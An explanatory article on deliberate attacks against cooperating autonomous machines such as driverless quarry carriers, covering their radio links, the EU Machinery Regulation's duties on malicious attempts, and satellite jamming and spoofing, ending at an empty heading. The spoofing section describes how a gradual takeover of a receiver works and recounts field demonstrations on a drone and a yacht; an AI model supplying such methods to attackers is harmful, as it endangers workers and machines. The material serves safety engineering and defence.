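# Intentional threats to cooperating autonomous systems: how attacks on positioning and machine-to-machine links become safety hazards

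## What is a cooperating autonomous system, and what do its communication links carry?

A cooperating autonomous system is a group of self-controlling machines that exchange information to do a shared task, such as driverless haulers in a quarry, trucks in a convoy or drones in a formation. Each machine steers and brakes by itself, but it receives much of the information it acts on by radio: its position, the positions of the others, its next task and the time. Someone who falsifies or blocks that information can cause a collision without touching a machine. A possible harmful event that someone brings about on purpose is called an intentional threat. Such threats are a newer concern for safety engineers than faults or foreseeable careless misuse.

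A well-documented example is a stone quarry near Gothenburg, Sweden. In August 2018, Volvo Construction Equipment (Volvo CE), which makes earth-moving machines, and the building company Skanska began a ten-week trial there of a concept called Electric Site. Eight small, driverless, battery-powered load carriers replaced three large haulers, according to Volvo CE's *Testing begins at world's first 'emission-free' quarry*. The machines were prototypes and the system was not for sale. Researchers at Mälardalen University, some working with Volvo engineers, used the site as their test case for safety analysis and published descriptions of its machines and messages.

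An excavator at the rock face feeds blasted rock into a mobile primary crusher. The carriers take the crushed rock along fixed tracks to a stationary secondary crusher, which breaks it into the sizes customers want. Charging stations and a parking area lie beside the tracks, and a site operator supervises from a control centre. People drive the excavator and the wheel loader, so human-driven and driverless machines work in the same area.

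### One load, from rock face to crusher

An empty carrier waits at the main decision point, a stopping place on the track, until the fleet server sends it a mission. The mission gives the GPS position of a loading place and may also include a list of positions and a speed profile for the drive, as Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat explain in *A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems*.

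The carrier can load by queuing under the primary crusher's conveyor belt or by driving to the wheel loader. The *SUCCESS Final Technical Report* (SUCCESS Project Team, 2020) describes the messages sent in the second case. The loader's operator requests a carrier on a display in the cab and can set a new loading point, since the rock pile shifts as material leaves. The loader sends the site server its own position, the loading point and the request. Fleet-management software turns these into a mission for one carrier, and the operator receives that carrier's identity number.

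On the way, the carrier reports its position to traffic-management software, which keeps carriers apart from one another and from human-driven machines. The carrier also has cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), which need no radio. A sensor at the entrance to the loading zone registers the carrier, which then requests permission to enter. If another carrier occupies the loading point, the server replies with a "queue" command. Once the first carrier receives an "exit" command and leaves, the second may enter at no more than 20 km/h. When the carrier is full, it receives a mission to the dump spot at the secondary crusher, tips its load, and goes to a charger or back to the decision point.

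Two other kinds of message can interrupt the trip. An operator can take over a single carrier by remote control if the server approves. The site operator and the drivers of the excavator and the loader can also press an emergency stop, which makes every carrier halt and set its parking brake, as Baumgart and Punnekkat describe in *A Model-Based Approach to Document a System-of-Systems*.

Safety depends heavily on the mission being correct. The SUCCESS Project Team simulated two carriers on a route of about fifteen path segments and put one wrong segment into one carrier's mission. In one run, the carrier only took an unplanned detour. With a different wrong segment, the two carriers met face to face on a fast stretch and collided. Both had collision avoidance, but they had too little time to brake. The simulation lists fast-track speeds of 50 metres per second (180 km/h), probably a slip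 for 50 km/h, so the run shows how a wrong mission can cause a collision but is little evidence of how likely one is. The team treated the wrong missions as faults, but the carriers would have collided in the same way if an attacker had written them.

### The four links

Everything the carrier receives from outside comes over one of four links.

| Link | What it carries | How often | Radio | What the carrier does with it |
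|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Signals that give position and time | Without pause | Satellite signals, receive only | Follows its track, stops at the loading point, reports its position |
| Machine-to-machine | Type, task and status of each machine; its position, speed and direction | Repeatedly, in assigned time slots | Short-range vehicle radio | Keeps its distance, coordinates loading |
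| Machine-to-server | Missions, queue and exit commands, stops; in return, position and status | Missions once per task, positions continuously, stops when needed | 4G, 5G or Wi-Fi; satellite in remote places | Drives, waits or stops |
| Shared time | Messages that correct the clock | At regular intervals | Usually the same radio as the data | Transmits in its slot, judges whether data is fresh |

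Satellite positioning uses global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS. The link is one-way, from satellite to receiver. The carrier uses its position to steer, and traffic management uses the same position to keep machines apart. The loading point in a mission is also a satellite position, supplied by the wheel loader.

*Clock Synchronization Considerations in Security Informed Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, by Lisova, Čaušević and colleagues, assumes that every machine broadcasts its activity and basic position data. One radio it considers is short-range equipment first intended for cars. Accounts of the quarry differ on how much of this traffic is direct. In the SUCCESS description, the loader's request passes through the site server. In *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, by Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat, the loader calls the carrier, which reports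 back on arrival. The difference matters for defence because a central server can check every message, but if it fails, all the machines lose contact.

Choosing a radio for the machine-to-server link involves trade-offs. Quarries often lie outside cellular coverage, and dust and rock obstruct the signal. Satellite communication reaches such places, but Lisova and colleagues note its limited bandwidth, long delays and cost. *Autonomous mobile machines in mines using 5G enabled operational safety principles* (Malm, Pakkala and Heikkilä, 2023) compares Wi-Fi with 5G. A machine on Wi-Fi has to disconnect from one station before connecting to the next, which can delay messages, and anyone may set up a station on Wi-Fi frequencies. A 5G network chooses between stations by signal quality and can use its own frequency. Some sites may add a separate network for the emergency stop alone.

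The server rarely sends new orders over this link, but the carrier still needs regular messages to confirm that the link is working. A European crane standard sets a limit of half a second for a crane to begin stopping after communication fails, and Malm and colleagues consider that a good estimate for driverless machines if no better figure exists. Under such a rule, the carrier needs a valid message at least twice a second.

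Cooperating machines also need a shared time. Every clock drifts, so the machines must repeatedly correct theirs against a reference. Two clocks are synchronised if the difference between them stays within a set bound. In the scheme that Lisova and colleagues assume, a machine may transmit only in its own time slot, and one with a wrong clock can transmit during its neighbours' slots and drown out their messages. The receiver also uses the time stamp on a message to judge its age. A carrier moving at 20 km/h covers almost 28 metres in five seconds, so a position that is five seconds old but stamped as current can be wrong by that much. Satellite receivers supply time as well as position, so a site that sets its clocks by them depends on one source for both.

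### Messages between road vehicles

The machine-to-machine link between road vehicles and their surroundings is called V2X, and three types of V2X message matter for safety. In an awareness message, a vehicle reports its own position and speed, much as the quarry machines do. In a perception message, it reports objects its sensors have detected, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van. An event warning goes out only when something has happened, such as a crash or a sudden stop ahead.

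Receivers must place different amounts of trust in the three types of message. An awareness message describes the sender, and a nearby vehicle can often check it against its own radar or camera. A perception message is most useful where the receiver cannot see for itself. Saidi (2023), in *Collective Reasoning for Safe Autonomous Systems*, describes four vehicles at a junction, each at a different distance and angle from the same pedestrian. Their reports are not equally reliable even when none has been falsified, and Saidi stresses that the ability to share information does not by itself make the group safe. An event warning leaves the least time for checking because it is meant to prompt a quick reaction.

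### Why nobody has a full view

Engineers class the quarry as a system of systems, meaning a group of systems that could each operate alone but together do what none can do individually. The usual reference is Maier's *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998), whose definition has only two tests. The parts must be able to do useful work when separated, and their owners must actually run them at least partly for their own purposes. Other accounts, such as *Coupling Component Systems towards Systems of Systems* (2008), credit Maier with five properties, adding evolution, emergent behaviour and geographic spread. The 1998 paper rejects geographic spread as a criterion, mainly because widely spread systems need different design approaches depending on whether their parts are independent.

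Volvo's trial is a borderline case under the strict tests. A wheel loader can work anywhere, but a carrier needs a server or a remote control, and Volvo developed the machines and the site management as one package. A later site with machines from several suppliers would meet the tests better. The quarry is closest to Maier's directed type of system of systems, in which a master system coordinates the rest.

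Evolution and emergence matter more for safety than the label does. The quarry evolves constantly as blasts change the ground, loading points move, carriers join or leave, and software updates alter how machines behave. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole system that no part has on its own. *System-of-Systems Complexity* (Kopetz, 2013) gives the example of deadlock in a computer network. The same thing would happen in the quarry if two carriers each occupied the stretch of track the other needed. Both would be following their orders correctly, and an engineer who inspected either one would find nothing wrong.

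The site manager's screen gives the most complete view of the system, because the site server collects the position, status and mission of every machine. But it shows only what the machines report, so its accuracy depends on the links. There is also no complete description of the design. Kopetz argues that there can be no fixed, authoritative specification, because each owner changes its own system when it needs to, with little regard for the whole. Suppliers often work in isolation, and Čaušević points out in *A Risk and Threat Assessment Approaches Overview in Autonomous Systems of Systems* that they will add no security measures beyond those in the contract. Baumgart and colleagues describe the consequence for safety analysis. An error in machine A may be harmless to A, so A's engineers never mark it as critical, but machine B can have an accident when A shares the bad data.

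Messages hold the parts together. Maier argues that in most cases the architecture of a system of systems is its communications. That is almost literally true in the quarry, where carriers without messages wait at the decision point.

### Safety, security and the vocabulary of attack

Safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health. Security is a system's ability to keep performing its critical functions despite threats. The two overlap only in part. A worn brake endangers people without an attacker, and a competitor who copies production figures breaches security without hurting anybody. An attack that falsifies a carrier's position and sends it towards a worker is both a security and a safety problem.

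The two fields also estimate risk differently, as Malm and colleagues explain. Components fail at random, at rates engineers can estimate. The likelihood of an attack depends on the attacker's knowledge and resources, so security specialists tend to grade the risk instead of calculating it.

A false loading point illustrates the other terms. A carrier that moves where people work is a hazard, a potential source of injury or damage to health. The possibility that someone sends the fleet a false loading point beside those people is an intentional threat. ("Threat" alone can have a wider meaning, as in the industrial security standard IEC 62443, which includes unintended actions.) If the site server accepts loading points without checking who sent them, that weakness is a vulnerability. The attack happens when someone exploits the weakness, the false point enters a mission and a carrier sets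 off towards it.

The attack surface is every point where an attacker can feed in, alter, delay or block information. In the quarry, these points include the satellite receiver and radio on each carrier, the display in the loader's cab, the sensor at the loading zone, the remote control, the servers and the time source. The surface also extends beyond the site, because a bought-in component can, as Čaušević warns, contain a vulnerability that nobody in the chain of responsibility knew about. A larger fleet also increases the attack surface. With eight small carriers instead of three large haulers, the quarry loses less production when one machine breaks down, but it has eight receivers and eight radios to protect.

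## Why is foreseeable misuse no longer the only threat to plan for?

Machine designers have long had to plan for people using a machine wrongly, known legally as reasonably foreseeable misuse. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), better known as the Machinery Regulation, defines it as use that is not intended in the instructions but that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". ISO 12100, the basic international standard on machine safety, has almost the same definition but refers to the designer's intent instead of the instructions. Its examples include carelessness, reflex reactions when something goes wrong, and pressure to keep a machine running. ISO's draft revision of the standard likewise groups foreseeable misuse with the operator's unintended behaviour in one clause.

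Suppose that late in a shift at the quarry near Gothenburg, the wheel loader's driver sets a new loading point outside the marked zone because the rock is closer there. A carrier then drives to that point, where a fitter is working. Nobody meant to harm the fitter, but drivers in a hurry take shortcuts, and a designer who had considered this would have made the display reject points outside the zone.

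An outsider who got into the site server could send the carrier to the same spot on purpose. Čaušević's 2017 overview of risk and threat assessment lists six assumptions engineers can make about autonomous systems of systems. The last is that these systems face both intentional and unintentional threats, and the overview equates the unintentional ones with foreseeable misuse. That is a little loose, because plenty of misuse is deliberate. A driver who overrides a warning to save ten minutes knows what the warning means. Misuse becomes an attack when the person wants the harm, or at least the disruption.

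The overview reports no attack on a quarry. Its argument is based on the design of cooperating autonomous systems, especially their use of public or semi-public networks and their unclear boundaries. These features are a good reason to expect that attackers could get in, but they don't show how often attackers try.

### What intent changes

A worn antenna makes one carrier lose its satellite signal now and then, wherever it happens to be, and the gaps grow over some weeks until a mechanic notices. But someone on the rim of the quarry with a jammer, a transmitter that drowns out the satellite signal for nearby receivers, can wait until two carriers approach each other on a narrow stretch and then switch it on, so that both lose their positions in the same second.

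An attacker can be far more dangerous than a random fault just by choosing when to act. Suppose, for illustration, that two carriers spend 20 seconds of every hour in places where a sudden loss of position could cause a collision. A random loss would fall within those 20 seconds about once in 180 times, while an attacker who can see the track could cause one then every time. The rarer these dangerous moments are, the more an attacker gains by waiting for them, but the more reason an engineer who considers only faults has to dismiss them.

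The jammer also affects both machines. If each receiver failed independently in one hour out of 1,000, both would fail in the same hour only once in a million hours. Safety engineers use this kind of calculation to justify a backup sensor or channel, but it holds only if the failures are independent. KAN's *Combating vulnerabilities with standards*, an article from the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, gives the example of lifts. One lift out of order is a nuisance, and wear is highly unlikely to stop many at once, but an attack on every system with the same control unit could be catastrophic. The quarry's eight carriers are the same type, so a weakness in one is probably a weakness in all of them. Engineers knew about shared failures before they worried about attackers, because a software bug is present in every machine that runs the software. But a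 bug causes failures only in machines that happen to meet its conditions, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for a weakness the machines share.

Attackers also adapt to safeguards. If the site's engineers make the display reject loading points outside the marked zone, that stops the driver's short cut, but an attacker can respond by choosing a point inside the zone while somebody is standing there.

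For these reasons, the engineer has no usable failure rate. The Machinery Regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of an injury, so an assessment still needs some idea of probability. But ten years without jamming are weak evidence about the eleventh, because a newly published method or an embittered former employee can suddenly make an attack more likely.

Faults may still be more common than attacks, since an attacker needs a motive, some knowledge and a way to reach the system, while a part such as a bearing fails through ordinary wear. A carrier that can stop safely when it loses its position is equally protected whether the cause is an old antenna or a jammer. Intent matters most where a design is safe only because two events rarely happen together, since an attacker can make them happen together.

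### How new was the claim?

Planning for deliberate attacks as part of safety was not very new. Čaušević cites papers from the early 1990s that treat safety and security together, including one from 1992 in which Burns, McDermid and Dobson tried to separate the two terms. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, already required engineers to consider malevolent or unauthorised action when determining hazards, alongside faults and foreseeable misuse. If they find such action reasonably foreseeable, the standard recommends a security threat analysis. Both provisions are in its clause on hazard and risk analysis. The 2017 overview describes the standard's definition of functional safety and its four integrity levels but omits this clause.

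So a safety engineer who followed IEC 61508 strictly was already considering attackers seven years before the overview appeared, but had little help in doing so. The standard leaves the methods of security analysis to other documents, and Čaušević is right that safety standards of the time did not cover security in any detail. In a project at Mälardalen University, researchers met Swedish companies that build software-heavy systems. All of the companies saw the need to treat safety and security in one process, but most had built separate, complementary processes. Their main difficulty was the lack of suitable standards. The overview found no standard that addressed both properties for systems of systems; the closest was SAE J3061, a cybersecurity guidebook for road vehicles. The claim's "no longer" is therefore wrong about when standards first covered attackers, though it is fair as a description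 of what most engineers were equipped to do.

ISO 21448 (2022), a later standard for road vehicles, draws the boundary differently. It deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when low sun blinds a camera. It covers foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", its term for deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. A driver who reads messages while the car steers itself is misusing the system. Hanging a weight on the steering wheel so that the car registers a hand is probably feature abuse. Sending the car false messages from the roadside is a security threat, which is covered by a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

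This division works as long as someone takes responsibility for each part, and feature abuse is the part most likely to be neglected. In the quarry, for example, a worker might tape over a carrier's lidar because the machine keeps braking for dust. Under ISO 21448's approach, that might count as abuse and fall outside the analysis. The Machinery Regulation's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse has no exception for deliberate acts, so the manufacturer has to plan for this if workers can be expected to do it.

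### How safety and security affect each other

When a plan covers both foreseeable misuse and intentional threats, measures against one can help or hinder measures against the other. Čaušević adopts a scheme by Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou (2010) that sets out four possible relations between such measures.

In a conditional dependency, one property holds only if the other does. Traffic management keeps the carriers apart only as long as their position reports are genuine, so a security breach there endangers people. Čaušević is most interested in this relation. In mutual reinforcement, a measure taken for one property also serves the other. For example, a check that rejects impossible jumps in position catches both a failing receiver and a clumsy forgery, so the site has to pay for only one check.

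Antagonism means that safety and security requirements conflict, as they do for the emergency stop. For safety, every carrier should obey a stop command at once, whoever gave it. For security, a carrier should first check that the command is genuine, or anyone with the right radio could halt the fleet. But a carrier that checks strictly might reject a real stop because its digital key had expired the night before. KAN reports that the research institute of the German statutory accident insurers examined a range of machine control systems and found that in many cases outsiders could corrupt the emergency stop remotely "with surprising ease". The article does not give the number of systems or the method, so the finding shows that the weakness exists in real products but is little evidence of how widespread it is. One plausible compromise is to accept stops readily but check restarts strictly,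 because a false stop usually only interrupts production, while a false restart can kill someone.

The remaining relation is independence, where safety and security do not affect each other. For example, a rail around the crusher keeps people from falling in, whether or not production figures are encrypted. Such independence probably becomes rarer as more of a site is networked. If the owner fits a radio-controlled lock to the gate in that rail, keeping people away from the crusher depends partly on the lock's security.

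### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Machinery Regulation will partly settle the matter when it replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The directive required control systems to withstand "external influences" but did not mention malice. The new rules exclude most road vehicles and aircraft, which have their own approval rules, and machines built for the military or the police. They would cover the quarry's carriers, but generally not a truck convoy or a drone formation.

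The European Union put the main provisions in Annex III, which lists the essential health and safety requirements. Under section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data on which the machine's compliance with the safety requirements depends, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. Hardware that carries signals or data relevant to accessing this software needs the same protection. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. After a crash, this evidence would help an investigator find out whether someone had altered a carrier's program. Section 1.2.1(f) requires the log of such interventions and of new safety software to remain available for five years after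 each upload.

The most important phrase for intentional threats is in section 1.2.1(a), which requires control systems to withstand external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. This section only partly overlaps with section 1.1.9. A jammer does not connect to anything or rewrite software, so it fits awkwardly under section 1.1.9, but it is plainly an external influence. The requirement on malicious attempts in section 1.2.1(a) applies only "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", and only to third parties, a term that the Regulation does not define. A dismissed programmer whose password still works presumably counts as a third party, but it is less clear whether an employee on shift does. Section 1.1.9 covers intentional corruption whoever commits it.

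For cooperating machines, a requirement in the general principles of the same annex may be just as important. The risk assessment must include risks from interactions between machines that work towards the same end and are arranged and controlled to function as an integral whole. Eight carriers under one fleet server seem to fit that description. Together with section 1.2.1(a), this requirement means that the assessment must cover false data that one carrier passes to another, as well as each carrier on its own.

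The manufacturer must carry out that assessment, and the definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who makes a product within the Regulation's scope and puts it into service for their own use. A quarry company that buys carriers, a loader and a server from three suppliers and combines them into one driverless operation could therefore be the manufacturer of the whole system. The company would then be responsible for risks that no single supplier covers, but it may know very little about radio security.

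A European standard, EN 50742, is to set out the technical details of the protection against corruption. According to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body, it covers a machine's interfaces to external systems and services but not those systems and services themselves. It would therefore cover the carrier's satellite receiver but not the satellites. Whether it would cover a fleet server is less obvious, and probably depends on whether the server is part of the assembly or a service that the site rents. Separate rules in the Regulation deal with lost connections and stopping.

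### Who decides which attacks are foreseeable?

The Regulation defines foreseeable misuse but not a foreseeable malicious attempt, and its test of "readily predictable human behaviour" does not apply well to attackers. Designers learn how workers behave by watching them and reading accident reports, but attackers hide, and successful attacks often go unrecorded.

An attack seems easier to foresee if the method is public, if someone has used it on similar machines, if it takes little money or access, and if somebody stands to gain. By that standard, jamming satellite reception is foreseeable, and so is sending a forged command to a radio control that accepts commands from any transmitter. KAN counts this type of weakness among the thousands of flaws researchers report each year. After such publications, a manufacturer could hardly claim that these attacks were unforeseeable.

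Whether an attack is foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. A manufacturer can foresee that someone may get a false mission into the fleet server, but cannot foresee a particular undiscovered flaw in a bought-in component. If the duty covers only foreseeable methods, almost every new attack falls outside it and the duty is weak. If it covers foreseeable kinds of harm, nearly everything falls within it, and the limits have to come from the words "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks". The second reading fits safety practice better, because engineers already plan for a broken brake line without predicting what will break it.

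A hauler may work for many years, and attack methods change faster than haulers do. If a machine keeps learning after sale, the manufacturer must consider the hazards of that learning that are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market. The text sets no comparable date for malicious attempts. Another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities in products with digital elements from 11 December 2027.

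The manufacturer makes the first judgement because it must ensure that the risk assessment is done. For some higher-risk categories of machinery, an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, must also examine the result. For other listed categories, this is required only if the manufacturer has not fully applied suitable harmonised standards, according to the draft minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Market surveillance authorities can challenge the judgement later, and a court may have to do so after an accident.

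CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), which the European farm machinery association signed in January with four other industry groups, argues that companies, authorities and notified bodies will interpret unclear requirements differently. The groups asked to delay sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1(f) until the Cyber Resilience Act applies. They did not single out the words on malicious attempts, although their argument fits those words at least as well. They also put the cost of compliance at more than €1 million for each platform architecture, the common technical base of a range of machines. About nine-tenths of that is for six full-time staff over two years, and the risk analysis itself accounts for €60,000. These are the industry's own figures, and they do not separate what the Machinery Regulation adds from what the Cyber Resilience Act would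 require anyway. The groups later changed their stated concern from safety to compliance. The January text warned of "different levels of safety across the EU", which the February update, published under the same title, replaced with "different approaches to compliance".

The European Trade Union Confederation had opposed an earlier version of the request in November 2025. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, the unions argued that the duty to address the hazards of remote access was not entirely new, and that companies that had been unwilling to prepare would not do so if given more time. The argument about unwilling companies is a guess about motives. The argument about the existing duty is stronger, but it concerns remote access, and the 2006 directive gave manufacturers no guidance on how determined an attacker they had to consider.

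The objection is partly right, but it supports adding guidance more than changing the wording. A list of named attacks would soon be out of date, and engineers have worked with "reasonably foreseeable" misuse for years because standards and accident records helped them decide what the phrase covered. They have hardly any such material yet for malicious attempts.

The European Commission told its expert group in April 2026 that it foresaw no delay and was instead giving priority to standards, with EN 50742 due in October. None of the amendments listed up to July 2026 in IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* changes either section. The Commission is also preparing a guide to the Regulation. The expert group approved its chapter on section 1.1.9 and points (a) and (f) of section 1.2.1 on 5 November 2026, eleven weeks before the rules apply, according to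 IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The Commission has released the chapter as a temporary and partial publication, and the wording may still change.

The guide will not be legally binding. When the expert group discussed seat belts in April, member states pointed out that courts would follow the legal text whatever the guide contained, and the same must be true for malicious attempts. In mid-November the drafters were still working on the explanations for autonomous mobile machines, which makers of driverless haulers need most.

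## How can satellite positioning be jammed or falsified, and has this caused accidents?

Satellite positioning is probably the easiest of the quarry's four links for an outsider to attack. An attacker needs a stolen password or a software flaw to get a false mission into the fleet server, but a carrier's satellite receiver picks up any signal of the right form that reaches its antenna, even from outside the fence. A carrier can also lose its position because of interference that isn't aimed at it, as seems to happen to many ships near war zones.

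### From signal delay to position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts a repeating code, along with data about its orbit and the time of sending. The receiver generates its own copy of the code and shifts it until it lines up with the incoming signal. The shift gives the travel time, and multiplying that by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a 100-nanosecond error in the travel time makes the distance wrong by about 30 metres.

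Distances to three satellites would be enough to fix a position if the receiver had a perfect clock. But receivers use cheap clocks, and an error of a thousandth of a second would make every distance wrong by 300 kilometres. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as a fourth unknown. For each satellite,

measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error

The receiver's clock error is the same in every equation, so four satellites give four equations for four unknowns, the three coordinates and the clock error. Solving them gives both position and time, and any additional satellites can be used to check the result.

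If every satellite signal arrives 100 nanoseconds late, the receiver still calculates the correct position, and only its clock is wrong. If the delays differ from one satellite to another, the calculated position changes. A forger can therefore choose delays that all fit the same false position, which gives the receiver equations it can solve just as well as the real ones.

Real satellite signals are easy to overpower. GPS satellites orbit at a height of about 20,000 kilometres, and their signals usually reach the ground well below the receiver's own thermal noise, according to *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026). The receiver can find them only because it knows the code to look for. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so a signal sent from one kilometre away arrives about 400 million times as strong as one sent with equal power from orbit.

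Civil GPS signals are also easy to imitate. Bhatti and Humphreys explain in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that military GPS codes are unpredictable by design, but the civil ones have traditionally had no encryption or authentication, and their specifications are public. Even the data in the civil signals is largely predictable.

### Losing the position and getting a wrong one

A jammed receiver can no longer determine its position. Spoofing replaces the real signals with counterfeits, so the receiver still reports a position, but it is wrong. An attacker can also record real signals in one place and rebroadcast them in another, which is called meaconing. Every receiver in the rebroadcast area then reports the position of the recording antenna.

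People usually notice jamming because the position disappears or an alarm sounds, and the machine can then switch to a backup. But people may miss the loss of signal if the equipment doesn't make it obvious. In June 1995, the GPS antenna cable of the cruise ship Royal Majesty came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda. The GPS unit switched to estimating the position from compass and speed, and the crew missed the change. The ship was 31 kilometres off course when it ran aground near Nantucket. Jamming could have had the same effect as this accidental disconnection.

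Spoofing often goes unnoticed and can even happen by accident. Argo and colleagues describe a 2017 navigation conference in Portland where someone failed to terminate a signal simulator properly. Many smartphones within about ten metres locked on to its signals and showed the wrong date or time.

A crude counterfeit makes the receiver's position jump, which even a simple check would catch. A gradual takeover avoids the jump by starting with counterfeit signals that match the real ones and so give the correct position. The attacker makes them slightly stronger until the receiver follows them instead, and then slowly moves the position they give away from the true one. The receiver never loses its signal, and its position never changes faster than the machine could plausibly move.

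The attacker must know the victim's true position to within metres for this to work, so a machine that moves unpredictably is better protected than a carrier on a fixed track.

### Field demonstrations

In June 2012, University of Texas researchers captured a civilian drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012, *Drone Hack*). The unmodified drone weighed about 4.5 kilograms and was hovering about 18 metres up when counterfeit signals from a hilltop some 620 metres away took over its receiver. The signals made the drone appear to be rising, so its flight controller made it descend. A safety pilot stood by to take over.

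The drone took its height from an altimeter rather than GPS. But its software still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict its next height, so false GPS data forced the drone down despite the independent altimeter.

The team controlled the drone only briefly. Once the receiver follows false signals, the autopilot can no longer correct its own errors, so the attacker has to steer instead. To do this, the attacker must know the drone's true position from moment to moment and how its controller will react. Shepard and colleagues concluded that such equipment can make a drone crash without much difficulty, but that precise control is hard. The ability to cause crashes would be enough to endanger a fleet of carriers working close together.

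UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* describes the test as the first known unequivocal demonstration that a UAV can be captured by GPS spoofing. Iran had claimed to have brought down a CIA drone by spoofing in December 2011, but Shepard and colleagues considered the claim highly questionable.

A year later the group steered a 65-metre yacht, the White Rose of Drachs, off its course in the Mediterranean with the captain's consent. Their false signals made the yacht appear to drift sideways at half a metre per second, as an ocean current might cause it to do. The captain corrected for the false drift, and the yacht ended up on a parallel course hundreds of metres away. "The ship actually turned and we could all feel it," Humphreys said in Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course*, but the chart showed a straight line.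 The experiment shows that a crew and its instruments can fail to detect false signals, but it did not test an attack from another vessel because the transmitter was on the yacht itself.

Bhatti and Humphreys also tested whether software could have raised an alarm by comparing GPS with the compass and the ship's speed through the water. They assumed the yacht had to stay within 200 metres of its line, as it might near a harbour. A false drift of half a metre per second would take it past that limit in under seven minutes. The best interval between checks was about four minutes, because the drift is hard to tell from normal variation over shorter intervals, and the ship could pass the limit between checks with longer ones. Even so, the calculated chance of failing to detect the worst attacks in time was about 90%. When the team ran the logged data through the detector, it missed the slow stage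 of the attack but usually caught a later stage, in which the drift was four times as fast.

Norway now holds trials of this kind every year at Jammertest, on the Arctic island of Andøya, where mountains shield most of the population from the signals. The organisers' own *Jammertest* (2026) describes it as the world's largest open test of its kind. The 2025 event drew 360 engineers from 120 companies, according to *The invisible war*, an article from FFI, Norway's defence research establishment. The 2026 event was scheduled for 14 to 18 September, and GIM International's *Jammertest returns to Andøya for large-scale GNSS resilience trials* lists four test areas, including a working airport.

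A trial at the 2024 event came closest to a slow takeover. A team from the Norwegian Metrology Service raised the strength of a false signal over about 40 minutes, until a map display showed the test site in the Norwegian Sea. The headline of TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026) links the 40 minutes to a rescue helicopter, but the article describes the helicopter's false track separately. The team also measured, in nanoseconds, how a clock set by the false signals drifted away from a reference clock connected by fibre to a receiver outside the test area. Without the reference clock, nobody at the site would have noticed the time error, although the map error was easy to see.

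### What ships' broadcasts reveal

Ships provide the largest record of interference outside such trials. Passenger ships and most other large vessels must broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and the position normally comes from GPS. When false signals cause the receiver to calculate a wrong position, the ship broadcasts that position.

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, searched the broadcasts of about 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025 for signs of false positioning signals. The Georgia Tech team's software predicted each ship's next position from its speed and direction. It flagged positions more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, positions on land and speeds above 60 knots. It counted an episode only if at least 70% of a ship's reports over half an hour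 were implausible. The software then looked for places where several ships had such episodes at the same time, because a strong false signal affects many ships while a faulty receiver affects only one.

The search found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, with a median length of 40 minutes, and 31 hot spots. The team found strong evidence of spoofing in 22 of the hot spots, 13 of which had outside corroboration. They also ran the software on 22 of the world's busiest ports where no spoofing had been reported. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of vessels in the typical port, so crowded water alone does not explain the hot spots. The corroboration varies in strength. For the Strait of Hormuz, it consists of earlier Iranian interference and the events of the 2026 Iran war rather than reports from the same weeks as the episodes.

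The study gives a lower bound on spoofing and would miss nearly all of the attacks that matter most in a quarry. It would have missed the yacht experiment, because only one ship was involved and the displacement was far below the 5-kilometre threshold, which is large enough that a whole quarry could fit within it. The study is good evidence that large-area spoofing is common, but it doesn't show how often someone covertly targets a single machine.

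Much of the interference with ships was probably aimed at other targets. Off Gaza, the reported positions of dozens of ships suddenly jumped to an airport in Jordan. Raymaker and colleagues suspect spillover from defences against drones and aircraft, because a ship's crew would not believe a position on land and the episodes became more frequent when fighting increased. They present this as a hypothesis, since AIS data do not show who transmitted a signal or from where. They also found between 16 and 215 ships under sanctions that had probably falsified their own reports, which deceives distant observers but does not interfere with any ship's receiver.

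Interference can also affect sites far from any war. On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships in the Gulf of Mexico appeared to jump at the same time. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) reports that interference affected seven ships approaching Long Beach in January 2026.

There are also records of deliberate attacks on chosen targets, mostly for theft. A US trucking association quoted in RF Design's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Targets Trucking* describes criminals who falsify trucks' locations to hide route changes. The association calls this GPS spoofing, but its description also fits altering the location data after the receiver has calculated it.

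### Accidents and their causes

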